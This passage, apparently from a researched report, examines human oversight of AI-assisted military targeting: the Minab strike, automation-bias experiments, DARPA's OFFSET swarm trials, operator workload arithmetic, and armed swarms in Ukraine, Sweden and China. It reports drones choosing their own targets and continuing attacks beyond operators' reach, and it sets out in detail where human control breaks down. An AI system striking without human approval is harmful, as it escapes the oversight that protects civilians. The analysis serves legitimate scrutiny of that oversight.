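Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and say that the compound would have been on the prepared target list, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that US officials have given to the press. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Accounts also conflict on the role of Claude, the Anthropic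 language model used alongside Maven. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

These accounts can be partly reconciled. If an old record lists a school as a military building, software that uses the record may recommend the school as a target even when the program is working correctly. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same record will find that they match, but the match isn't evidence that the target is valid, because both rely on one outdated entry. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, and he may well be right, but protecting the children required someone to look at a recent photograph. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in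 Iranian business listings.

More time would not have been enough in Minab either, unless the officer had used it to consult a new source of information. Oliverio reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Neither war shows how often an officer would have resisted bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this in a simulated drone mission. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants each played 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had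 to remember which one it had carried.

A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed. The participants did not know that its responses were random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and never told them whether an answer was right.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and reversed the decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference. In the second experiment, which used virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, participants again reversed their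 decisions in most cases of disagreement.

If people's first answers were as accurate before disagreements as overall, the published percentages imply that they abandoned about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. Their own memory therefore still had some influence. But because most first answers were right, the robot's random disagreement caused more mistakes than it corrected.

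The participants had the safeguard of forming their own judgement before they heard the robot's, but in most disagreements they switched to the robot's. They were most likely to switch when they had been unsure at first, which is also when an officer is most likely to want advice.

Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate military targeting. Participants could rely only on their memory of a brief flash, whereas an officer can usually reopen a file or ask for another image, so the 58 percent figure can't be applied to a command centre. The experiment is closest to the situation B. described, in which officers did not look at the underlying evidence.

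Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024). In a target identification task, respondents gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to slightly distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction to a targeting program could make them trust it more than no introduction would, and leave them less careful than thorough training would.

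In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. Unlike the officers in Gaza whom B. described, they had no commander shouting for more targets.

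Cadets are also not serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how armed forces work with AI as limited. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. This is mildly reassuring about moral advice but weak evidence about automation bias, because people who defer to a machine may sincerely believe that they weighed its advice. Holbrook and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what people did.

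Puscas's warning about reliable systems has some experimental support. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. B. described the same tendency among officers using Lavender. They checked its results at first, but once it seemed to be right most of the time, they checked only that the target was a man.

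### When machine advice reduces mistakes

People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner. They say the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Puscas instead blames the crew's overconfidence in Aegis. Because these accounts conflict, the case isn't simple proof that crews trust machines too much.

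B. made a similar argument for Lavender, claiming to trust a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The IDF argues that its tools make analysts' work more precise and less prone to error. Albergotti suggests that software could have prevented the Minab strike by comparing old and new satellite images or simply searching the internet. This is persuasive, but it concerns software that looks for reasons not to attack. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could make targeting more accurate, but concludes that Israel's use of it had more to do with speed.

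The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues cannot show that advice is harmful in general, because the robot's advice was random. Suppose instead that the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, that its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, and that people change their answers at the same rates as before. The results would look like this:

| | Right answers in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 72 |
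| Person with the machine's advice | 86 |
| Machine alone | 90 |

The advice helps the person a great deal, but the person corrects only three or four of the machine's ten mistakes and overrules it about seven times when it is right. A government could truthfully report that its officers make fewer mistakes with the software, even though they miss most of the software's mistakes. If the officer's only purpose were to catch errors, removing the officer would be better on these invented numbers. But a count of right answers does not measure the officer's other purposes, such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

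To show that a program's advice reduces error in war, a military would have to give the same cases to officers alone, to the software alone and to officers using the software, at the pace of real operations. Independent investigators would need to establish the right answers, and some cases should contain planted mistakes. The military would also have to count civilians wrongly approved as targets separately from militants missed, because overall accuracy can improve while more civilians die. The 90 percent figure reported for Lavender meets almost none of these conditions. It includes no comparison with analysts working alone and covers only people the program had already marked.

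The number of attacks also matters. If software halves the share of attacks that are wrongful but lets a force carry out ten times as many, the number of wrongful attacks rises fivefold. Lewis considers the lack of investigation after strikes a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a force that doesn't examine the results can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

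## One supervisor for more than a hundred robots: the OFFSET trials

The officers in Gaza and Iran considered one target at a time. Someone who supervises a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate among themselves, may face many targets at once and must also track the robots. Much of the public evidence on whether one person can do this comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2017. It aimed to let a small infantry unit send 250 or more air and ground robots into a city.

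Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, did not want 100 to 250 soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands", and said that methods for controlling one robot or five do not scale to a hundred (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*).

Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built swarms from small commercial drones and rovers and tested them in mock towns on military bases. The target swarm size rose from 50 robots to 100 and then 250 (Chung, *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, 2021). The missions also grew, from isolating a building for half an hour to seizing about eight city blocks in four to six hours. In the last of six exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the two teams together fielded more than 300 robots (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021).

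The robots carried no weapons. Printed square codes on walls and boxes stood for bombs, hostile fighters, civilians and the person the swarm had to capture. A robot "attacked" by sending a Bluetooth signal from close by.

### Plays instead of joysticks

The Raytheon team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander used two hand controllers to pick a place and an instruction (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). Northrop's operator used a mouse to draw shapes and gestures on a laptop map. In both systems the instructions were like plays in a team sport, and included surveying an area, cordoning off a building and following an object.

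A Raytheon commander who wanted to know what was on the walls of a building would start this sequence:

1. The commander selects the building and chooses "surveil".
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picks nearby drones with suitable cameras, unless the commander has named particular drones.
3. Each drone plans its own route around trees and power lines.
4. A drone that reads a code looks the number up in a table and reports what it stands for. An icon appears in the commander's headset.
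5. If a drone's battery runs low, another can take its place.

The commander could also load a plan written before the mission and release it in phases. Northrop's operator once used nine instructions and 14 shapes on the map to send out all available robots.

The robots also reacted to threats by themselves. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the example of a robot that recognises an inescapable danger, interrupts its journey and engages the threat. The operator has chosen the robot's destination but has not approved an attack.

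The printed codes removed the hardest part of the job, because a robot that came close enough could read from the code whether a figure was hostile, friendly or harmless. In the farming valley, the equivalent would be painting "irrigation pipes" on the side of the farmer's flatbed in letters every drone can read. Adams and colleagues accept that real image recognition would make more mistakes and might add to the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use, because the pictures were poor and the drones kept losing contact. The commander therefore worked mostly from icons and had little chance to check the evidence behind them.

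### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title. They followed two commanders through twelve shifts around the last exercise. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

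Of 12,181 usable scores, 377, or about 3 percent, were in the overload range. The share was 16 percent when one commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible while official visitors watched. The next day, the same commander was overloaded for four minutes and 15 seconds without a break.

Few robots were moving during that longest overload. The communications network had been failing, the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander's instructions weren't getting through. The longest overload on the visitors' day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active. It seems that finding out what was happening could be harder than directing many robots that worked properly.

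The other commander recalled a time when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team kept giving orders. A workload score can't reveal this problem, because a commander with outdated information may be calm.

The study has several other weaknesses:

- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. Soldiers had yet to try commanding the swarm.
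- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in visual workload from a model of a different task. One commander considered vision the heaviest part of the job.
- The noise meter broke down on every shift, and random values based on its good readings replaced the missing ones.
- Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with simulated robots only.

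The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the main days, one commander had between 81 and 93 real robots available. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in 35 minutes, many of them more than once, so they were not all moving at the same time.

Northrop's team put one operator in charge of more robots, 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. But the operator worked with a swarm commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who watched the robots' condition, and a field officer and eight or nine support staff who looked after the machines. The rovers could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance.

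These results are good evidence that a specialist can send about a hundred robots around a town and get useful work out of them. Neither team measured whether its operator would notice a robot that was about to attack the wrong person.

### How many robots fit into a minute

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage before some wait too long for attention. Taranta and colleagues credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions.

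Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. While the first robot works alone, the operator can attend to six others for 10 seconds each, then return to the first when it needs help.

The formula overestimates the fan-out because it leaves out the time an operator needs to remember what each robot was doing. If every switch takes five seconds, the operator can serve only three other robots and get back to the first within 60 seconds, so the fan-out drops from seven to four. The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and never need help at the same moment. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that no single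 manageable swarm size exists. Earlier work that Taranta and colleagues cite put the limit at eight to twelve robots for one operator.

An operator who managed 150 robots one at a time, spending 10 seconds on each, would need robots that could work alone for almost 25 minutes. The Raytheon team's drones needed new batteries after 10 to 20 minutes. In OFFSET, the operator instead gave one instruction to many robots. If a 10-second instruction directs a group of 20, and each group can work alone for 60 seconds, the operator can manage seven groups, or 140 robots.

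### Why approving attacks takes more time

An operator can direct 20 drones with one instruction because they all have the same job, but can't approve attacks that way. If the drones find 20 trucks, somebody has to check whether each one is a launcher and who is standing next to it.

Suppose 100 drones each find a possible target once every 25 minutes, so the operator receives four requests a minute. If each request takes 20 seconds, the operator needs 80 seconds to handle one minute's requests. After ten minutes, the operator has handled 30 of 40 requests, and a new one has to wait three minutes and 20 seconds. During that wait, a truck flagged as a possible target may park beside an apartment block.

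An operator who has just enough time on average will also fall behind, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time, the average wait is *s* × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)), where *s* is the time for one request and *u* is the share of the operator's time that requests take up. With 20 seconds for each request, the waits are as follows:

| Requests per minute | Attention needed per minute | Average wait before the operator looks |
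|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2.5 | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 60 seconds | keeps growing |
| 4 | 80 seconds | keeps growing |

If the operator must approve each attack (a human in the loop), the drones wait in the queue and may lose their targets. If the operator instead has 20 seconds to veto each attack (a human on the loop), most attacks in a long queue would go ahead before the operator had looked at them.

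Four requests a minute is not extreme for a swarm of this size. In one of Northrop's runs, 100 robots detected 600 coded objects in about 20 minutes, or 30 a minute. Some of these were harmless, such as building labels. But if only one detection in ten had required a decision on whether to attack, the operator would have had to make three a minute, with no time for anything else.

Twenty seconds is also very little time, about as long as the Israeli officer B. described spending on each name from Lavender. If an operator needs two minutes per request to look at the footage and consider who is nearby, handling four requests a minute would take eight people working without a pause.

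### Who coordinates the swarm

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the operator knows what the drones will do next. How safe that assumption is depends on how they coordinate. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes four methods, which can be illustrated with 20 drones searching the valley:

- *Centralised*: one program gives each drone a strip of land to search.
- *Hierarchical*: the program gives a quarter of the valley to each of four lead drones, and each lead drone divides its quarter among its group.
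- *Consensus*: the drones vote or bid for strips among themselves.
- *Emergent*: nobody assigns anything. Each drone moves away from its neighbours and towards ground that nobody has searched, and as a result the drones spread out over the valley.

A swarm with a central planner is easier to predict, but losing the planner can cripple it. Consensus and emergent swarms have no single point of failure and need less contact with the operator, which is useful where an enemy jams radio links. However, each drone acts only on what it and its neighbours can detect.

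Both OFFSET teams relied heavily on central programs, so the results come mainly from the more predictable kinds of swarm and may not hold for emergent ones. Raytheon's dispatcher passed on the commander's instructions. Northrop's robots bid for tasks, but the team could not command them if the central program that issued the tasks failed. At an earlier exercise, Northrop also tried software that let robots take on tasks when they could reach other robots but not the command post. That is useful for a search, but with armed drones, attacks could continue after the supervisor has lost contact.

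Emergent behaviour is hard to predict because no line of code describes it. It comes from how the drones react to one another and to their surroundings, and the number of possible situations grows extremely fast with the number of drones. If each drone is either searching, following something or returning home, ten drones can be in 59,049 combinations of states, and 100 drones in about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Engineers can test only a tiny share of these. Verbruggen adds that testing every drone individually does not establish how the group will behave, and that programmers often build in some randomness to stop all the drones from doing the same thing at once.

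A harmless rule can lead to a dangerous result. For example, each drone might fly towards places where its neighbours report launchers. If one drone mistakes the farmer's flatbed for a launcher, two others come to look. They use the same image-recognition model, so they make the same mistake, and their reports attract five more. Nobody programmed the swarm to gather over a farmer, but the operator now sees eight drones that all seem to confirm the target.

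### When stepping in makes things worse

An operator who notices a problem may make it worse by acting at the wrong moment. A swarm needs time to carry out a command, because the drones have to pass it on and rearrange themselves. If a swarm has split around a hill and the operator tells it to regroup, some drones may turn before others have received the message. The operator still sees a split swarm and may send a second order with a new meeting point. Some drones then head for the first point and others for the second, and the swarm breaks up further.

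It can be better to leave a swarm alone until it has settled, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen describes this as highly counterintuitive and warns that such swarms may not suit tasks that require time-critical decisions.

Stopping an attack is one of those tasks. An operator who has learned to wait for the swarm to settle may wait too long when a school bus pulls up beside the target. Engineers could reduce the conflict with a separate command that locks every weapon but leaves the drones' movements unchanged. That command would still have to reach every drone, and Raytheon's vehicles regularly lost contact when buildings came between them and the base station. A lock that depends on receiving a message is therefore weaker than one that stays on until a message releases it.

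### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Swarms also change size during a mission as drones crash, run out of power or arrive as reinforcements. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects the person watching. Their 34 participants saw seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and the participant had to report its colour and rate their workload.

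Participants tended to report the same or a higher workload for a clip if the previous one had shown slightly more drones than if it had shown the same number. If the previous clip had shown slightly fewer, their workload was the same or lower. This pattern disappeared with larger changes, but after an increase of eight drones, participants identified the missing drone less often than when the number stayed the same.

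The small changes had modest effects, and watching dots for seven seconds is very different from commanding a swarm. Still, the results suggest that an operator who has just lost a few drones should not be assumed to have spare attention for more approvals. Hunt and colleagues also suggest that designers could use large changes to "shock" operators out of their leftover workload. That seems a poor idea for armed drones, because several participants described stress or panic when the number jumped.

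In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target. The robots could not detect hazards such as a spreading fire, so participants received warnings and tapped squares on the map to keep robots out of them. They could also swipe to steer nearby robots. Participants got at least one robot close to the target in 98 percent of the tasks and kept more than half of the robots working in nearly 94 percent.

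All the participants used the same interface, so these figures do not show how much its design helped. The measure of success is also better suited to judging losses of cheap robots than to judging attacks. A search can succeed even if the operator loses eight robots out of 20, but nobody would accept eight wrongful attacks out of 20. However, the experiment does illustrate how a supervisor can help without looking at each robot. The participants knew about hazards that the robots could not detect, and they kept the whole swarm away from them with one tap.

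### Control at group level

This is the basis of the best reply to the overload objection. On this view, an operator should not have to give four approvals a minute, just as a platoon leader does not approve every shot. The operator should instead decide where the drones may go, what they may attack, for how long and how many times, and step in when circumstances change. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the OFFSET commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

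The argument works well for moving and searching. It also works for attacks if one judgement covers everything the drones might find, as on a stretch of road that only the enemy uses. A supervisor who knows that farmers harvest on Thursdays could protect more people by closing the fields to the swarm that day than by examining boxes on a screen.

However, in a valley where farm trucks and launchers use the same roads, the play "attack any launcher" relies on the software to tell them apart. The supervisor's workload falls only because no human is making that judgement any more. The comparison with a platoon leader also fails here, because each soldier is a person who can recognise a farmer and hold fire.

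Verbruggen also objects that ready-made plays reflect their designers' intentions and leave the operator little room to change course. One OFFSET commander similarly complained that, although running a prepared plan took little effort, the software offered no real way to amend it when new intelligence or threats appeared.

A force could combine the two kinds of control by directing the swarm's movements as a group and requiring a separate decision for each attack. It would then have to limit the number of requests to what its supervisors can handle. If each decision takes two minutes, one supervisor can make at most 30 an hour, which for a swarm of 100 drones is one decision per drone every 200 minutes. The swarm would still greatly reduce the number of people needed to search the valley, but it would reduce the number needed to decide what to attack by far less. Armed forces that adopt swarms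 to save staff therefore have a reason to resist such a limit.

Adding a second supervisor may not halve the workload. In the last OFFSET shift, the Raytheon team's two commanders ran the swarm together, one in charge of the west side of the town and the other of the east. One said the split lowered their workload because they trusted their colleague to look after the other side. The other found it harder, partly because it was not always clear whose orders had caused what was happening near the boundary.

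## Drone swarms under one operator in 2025 and 2026

The armed swarms used in combat since OFFSET are much smaller than those in its trials. A Ukrainian crew usually flies three drones. Larger swarms have appeared in tests and on Chinese state television, and most accounts of them come from the companies and armed forces that built them.

### Three drones over a trench

The best-documented case uses software from Swarmer, a Texas-based company with teams in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces first used it around 2024 to lay mines, and by September 2025 they were increasingly using it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). An anonymous officer told The Wall Street Journal that one unit had used it more than a hundred times. That unit typically flies three drones,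 other crews have reportedly flown eight, and the company has tested 25, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* describes a crew made up of a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator sets a zone for the drones to search. One drone films it, and the operator orders a strike on a target marked in the video. The other two drones carry up to 25 small bombs each. The software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs, and the bombers keep attacking until they detect that they have destroyed the target. The operator can abort the mission but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, a limit meant to protect the link from enemy interference.

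On this account the operator approves each target but not each bomb. The Wall Street Journal's own wording is less clear. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, the operator gives the drones a zone "and the command to engage when it is spotted". That could mean an order given after someone has seen the enemy position, so that a human approves every target, or a standing order to attack whatever the drones find, so that the software chooses the targets.

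The officer said the same mission needs nine people without the software, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The six people the software replaces presumably include pilots who watched their own drone's camera, so fewer people now see the target and could object.

How common these attacks are is less clear. Swarmer told investors that it had completed more than 100,000 combat missions, roughly a thousand times the officer's figure for one unit, but the company may well be counting flights by single drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* concludes that nobody has used swarms "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine, but it counts only groups that react collectively to new situations, and three drones bombing a trench may not qualify. The officer's testimony is good evidence that one unit has made these attacks repeatedly, but it shows little about wider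 use.

### Tests in Florida, England and Sweden

In January 2026 one operator used three drones running software from the company Auterion to destroy three targets at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. According to Auterion's announcement, as reprinted in Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. In the reprint, American troops conducted the operation, but Auterion (2026) writes on its own site that they observed it. Who operated the drones matters because a company engineer who knows the product could supervise them much better than the average soldier.

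In June, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial by soldiers on Salisbury Plain in England. Australian, British and American operators launched up to six drones at a time and gave them areas to survey. The software divided up each area, and the drones sent pictures back to a device the soldiers carried. Because the task was a survey, nobody had to approve an attack.

The Swedish test went furthest in leaving the choice of target to software, though it involved a single drone rather than a swarm. It took place on a range at Karlskoga in January 2026, and the press reported it that September. The BAE Systems drone ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout. It spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that people set the limits, one of them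 pressed a button to start, and a standby pilot with a working link never stepped in. The headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

The humans therefore approved an area and a set of priorities, and the pilot was on the loop. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) reports that the screen in the demonstration showed the designation of a military vehicle and an identification probability of 89 percent. A standby pilot could see from this how the software had identified the object, but would need the picture itself to judge whether the identification was right.

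Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the company's software ranks targets. The paper names a different drone and doesn't mention a bomb, so it may describe another flight in the same trials. The drone looks for three kinds of vehicle, including missile launchers, and scores each detection with a weighted formula. If the formula multiplied a target's value by the software's confidence, a launcher worth 10 points at 60 percent confidence would score 6, while a radar vehicle worth 6 points at 95 percent would score 5.7. The drone would attack the supposed launcher instead of the near-certain radar vehicle, despite a 40 percent chance that the launcher was something else, such as a farmer's flatbed. Requiring a minimum confidence for any attack would reduce this risk if the software's percentages are accurate.

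### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles from different makers. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme began in January 2026 as a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asks for software that lets people "work the way they already command", by stating the effects they want, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Operators could give orders by voice, text or touch.

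On 19 November, the Pentagon announced progress on software to let one operator command mixed drone fleets. It did not say how many vehicles one operator had directed, who would approve a strike or what the vehicles would do under jamming, and it will publish the results only when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

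TechSpot reports that in a private test in California, someone typed a command into software made by the company Scout AI. A large AI model planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and a drone, which found a target and destroyed it with explosives.

Plain-language orders save the commander effort but leave more for the software to interpret. "Clear the farm road of launchers by noon" doesn't specify whether the fields beside the road count, or how sure the software must be that a truck is a launcher. A human subordinate might ask, and software could similarly show the commander the exact area, target types and end time it has inferred, then wait for confirmation. Donovan requires that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", which is hard with a mixed fleet and harder still over a bad radio link.

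### Ninety-six drones, or two hundred

The largest reported numbers of drones under one operator come from China, where the state-owned company CETC claims that one person can control all 96 drones in its Atlas system, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). One vehicle launches 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle manages up to 96, according to United24 Media. In a test shown on state television, the drones faced three similar targets in a strike zone. OODA Loop's *China unveils 96-unit autonomous kill chain drone swarm with 3-second launch speed* describes the system as joining reconnaissance, target selection and strike in one chain.

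A second claim, broadcast on 20 January 2026, is that a single soldier controlled more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology (Asia Society, 2026). DroneXL (2026) describes the drones as fixed-wing aircraft.

Neither claim specifies what the operator approves. One person could not review each strike by so many drones quickly enough to be useful, so "control" here more likely means launching the swarm and assigning it a task, as in OFFSET.

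### One attack, minute by minute

Suppose a crew using Swarmer's software is hunting the rocket launcher in the farming valley. In this example, the operator receives video continuously but can send a message only at the start of each minute. The times below are invented.

| Time | What happens | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The operator sends the drones a search zone. | Change or cancel the mission |
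| 4:10 | The video shows a truck with long tubes beside a barn, marked as a target. | Refuse to order a strike |
| 5:00 | The operator orders the strike. | Abort at the next message, in a minute |
| 6:00 | Nothing looks wrong, so the operator sends nothing. | **Last moment to stop the first bombs** |
| 6:10 | A school bus pulls up beside the truck. | Wait for 7:00 |
| 6:50 | The first bomber releases its bombs, which fall for five seconds. | Wait for 7:00 |
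| 7:00 | The operator sends the order to abort. | Stop any further attack |

The human approved this target and had a working abort command, but could not protect the children on the bus. If the operator needs ten seconds to notice a danger and decide, the danger has to be visible by 5:50, 65 seconds before the bombs land. A bus travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers more than 500 metres in that time, so it may not have been in the picture at 5:50.

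The operator also doesn't know at 6:00 that this is the last chance to abort, because the drones choose when to release the bombs. A display could show the expected release time next to the time of the next message. It would be better to let bombers release only in the few seconds after a scheduled message. In the example, the first bomber would wait until just after 7:00, and the abort order would reach it in time. This rule would delay the attack by at most a minute.

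If "once a minute" only means that the operator must leave a minute between messages, an operator who sent nothing at 6:00 could still abort at 6:20 and save the bus.

The abort order at 7:00 would also matter, because the bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is gone. By then, people from the farm may be running towards the wreck to help.

### When the link is jammed

If jamming blocks every message after 5:00 in this example, the last moment to prevent the attack is just before the operator orders it. For a drone that chooses its own target, as in Sweden, the last moment would be just before someone presses the start button.

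Ukrainska Pravda reports that Swarmer's drones coordinate over short distances, which makes the links between them harder to jam, although at one stage they exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network. These links help the drones keep operating, but they do not help an operator who wants to stop them. It is unclear from published accounts of the system whether the bombers hold their bombs or continue if they lose contact with the operator.

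The Chinese developers are more explicit about what their drones do when signals are jammed or lost. A researcher at the defence university claims that its drones plan their own routes under jamming, according to DroneXL, and CETC's engineers say that "even with zero signal" their drones "still know how to complete the mission together". Both claims come from the drones' makers. The flight in Sweden showed that the software could select and attack a target without the pilot's help. Because the link worked throughout, it did not show how the drone would behave if a pilot tried to stop it and couldn't.

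Scaleout's drones store what they detect while the link is down and send it when the link returns. An operator may receive a truck's position several minutes late, so the time of the sighting should be as prominent as the percentage. If the drone itself loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the chase when it detects the target again. In the valley, the launcher could drive behind the barn and the farmer's flatbed could come out the other side. The software would have to tell the two trucks apart, even if both matched "launcher".

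If a swarm keeps operating after losing its link to the operator, an enemy can remove human control by jamming that link. Engineers could prevent this by making permission to attack expire after, say, two minutes unless the operator renews it, but jamming would then disarm the swarm. Russia may already have chosen to let some drones attack without such renewal. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage from several attacks believe Russia lets AI select the final target for some attack drones, including one that crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its wreckage killed three civilians, but the drone was apparently heading for a petrol station, so the software had not chosen them as targets.

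### Approving an area instead of a target

Commanders have long approved attacks without choosing every target. An artillery officer orders fire on an area of ground, and a naval commander may order a submarine to sink any enemy warship in an area of sea. Arguably, a commander who gives drones an area and a class of target is doing the same thing with a new weapon. The drone may even be safer than an artillery shell, because with good recognition software it might turn away from a farmer who has just arrived, which a shell can't do.

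The comparison with artillery holds only for a short time, because the contents of the area change after the commander approves it. Suppose farm vehicles enter the zone at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/120). This is less than 1 percent for shells that land one minute after the order, 15 percent for a drone that searches for 20 minutes, and 78 percent for one that searches for three hours. The limits on area and duration in the Geneva text address this problem.

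The submarine can wait much longer, but its captain looks at each ship before firing. When a drone identifies the targets, the value of approving the class "launcher" depends on how well the software recognises launchers. The closest precedent is the minefield, where someone approves the area but not the individual victims. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because the mines keep killing civilians who arrive after the soldiers have left.

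The target can also change during a mission, because Scaleout designed its software to react without the operator if something with a higher priority comes into view. A commander might approve a search of the valley after seeing one radar vehicle there, and the drone might instead attack a truck that arrived an hour later and that no human has looked at.

Approval by area is easiest to defend when what is in the area hardly changes, as in a closed military compound, and the approval lasts only a short time. A three-hour search of the valley could be split into nine 20-minute periods, with a person checking recent pictures before each one. The commander's knowledge would then never be more than 20 minutes old. But the drones would need a working link at the start of every period, and would have to stop searching for targets without it.

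## Finding targets from the brain signals of one or several observers

The officers and drone operators in the earlier cases approve or stop an attack by a deliberate act, such as tapping a screen. A reactive brain–computer interface instead reads the brain's automatic response to a picture. Military researchers have used such interfaces mostly to search through pictures quickly, so that a person can then examine the few that matter. How much protection that person offers depends on which pictures the search selects.

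### From a flash to a ranked list

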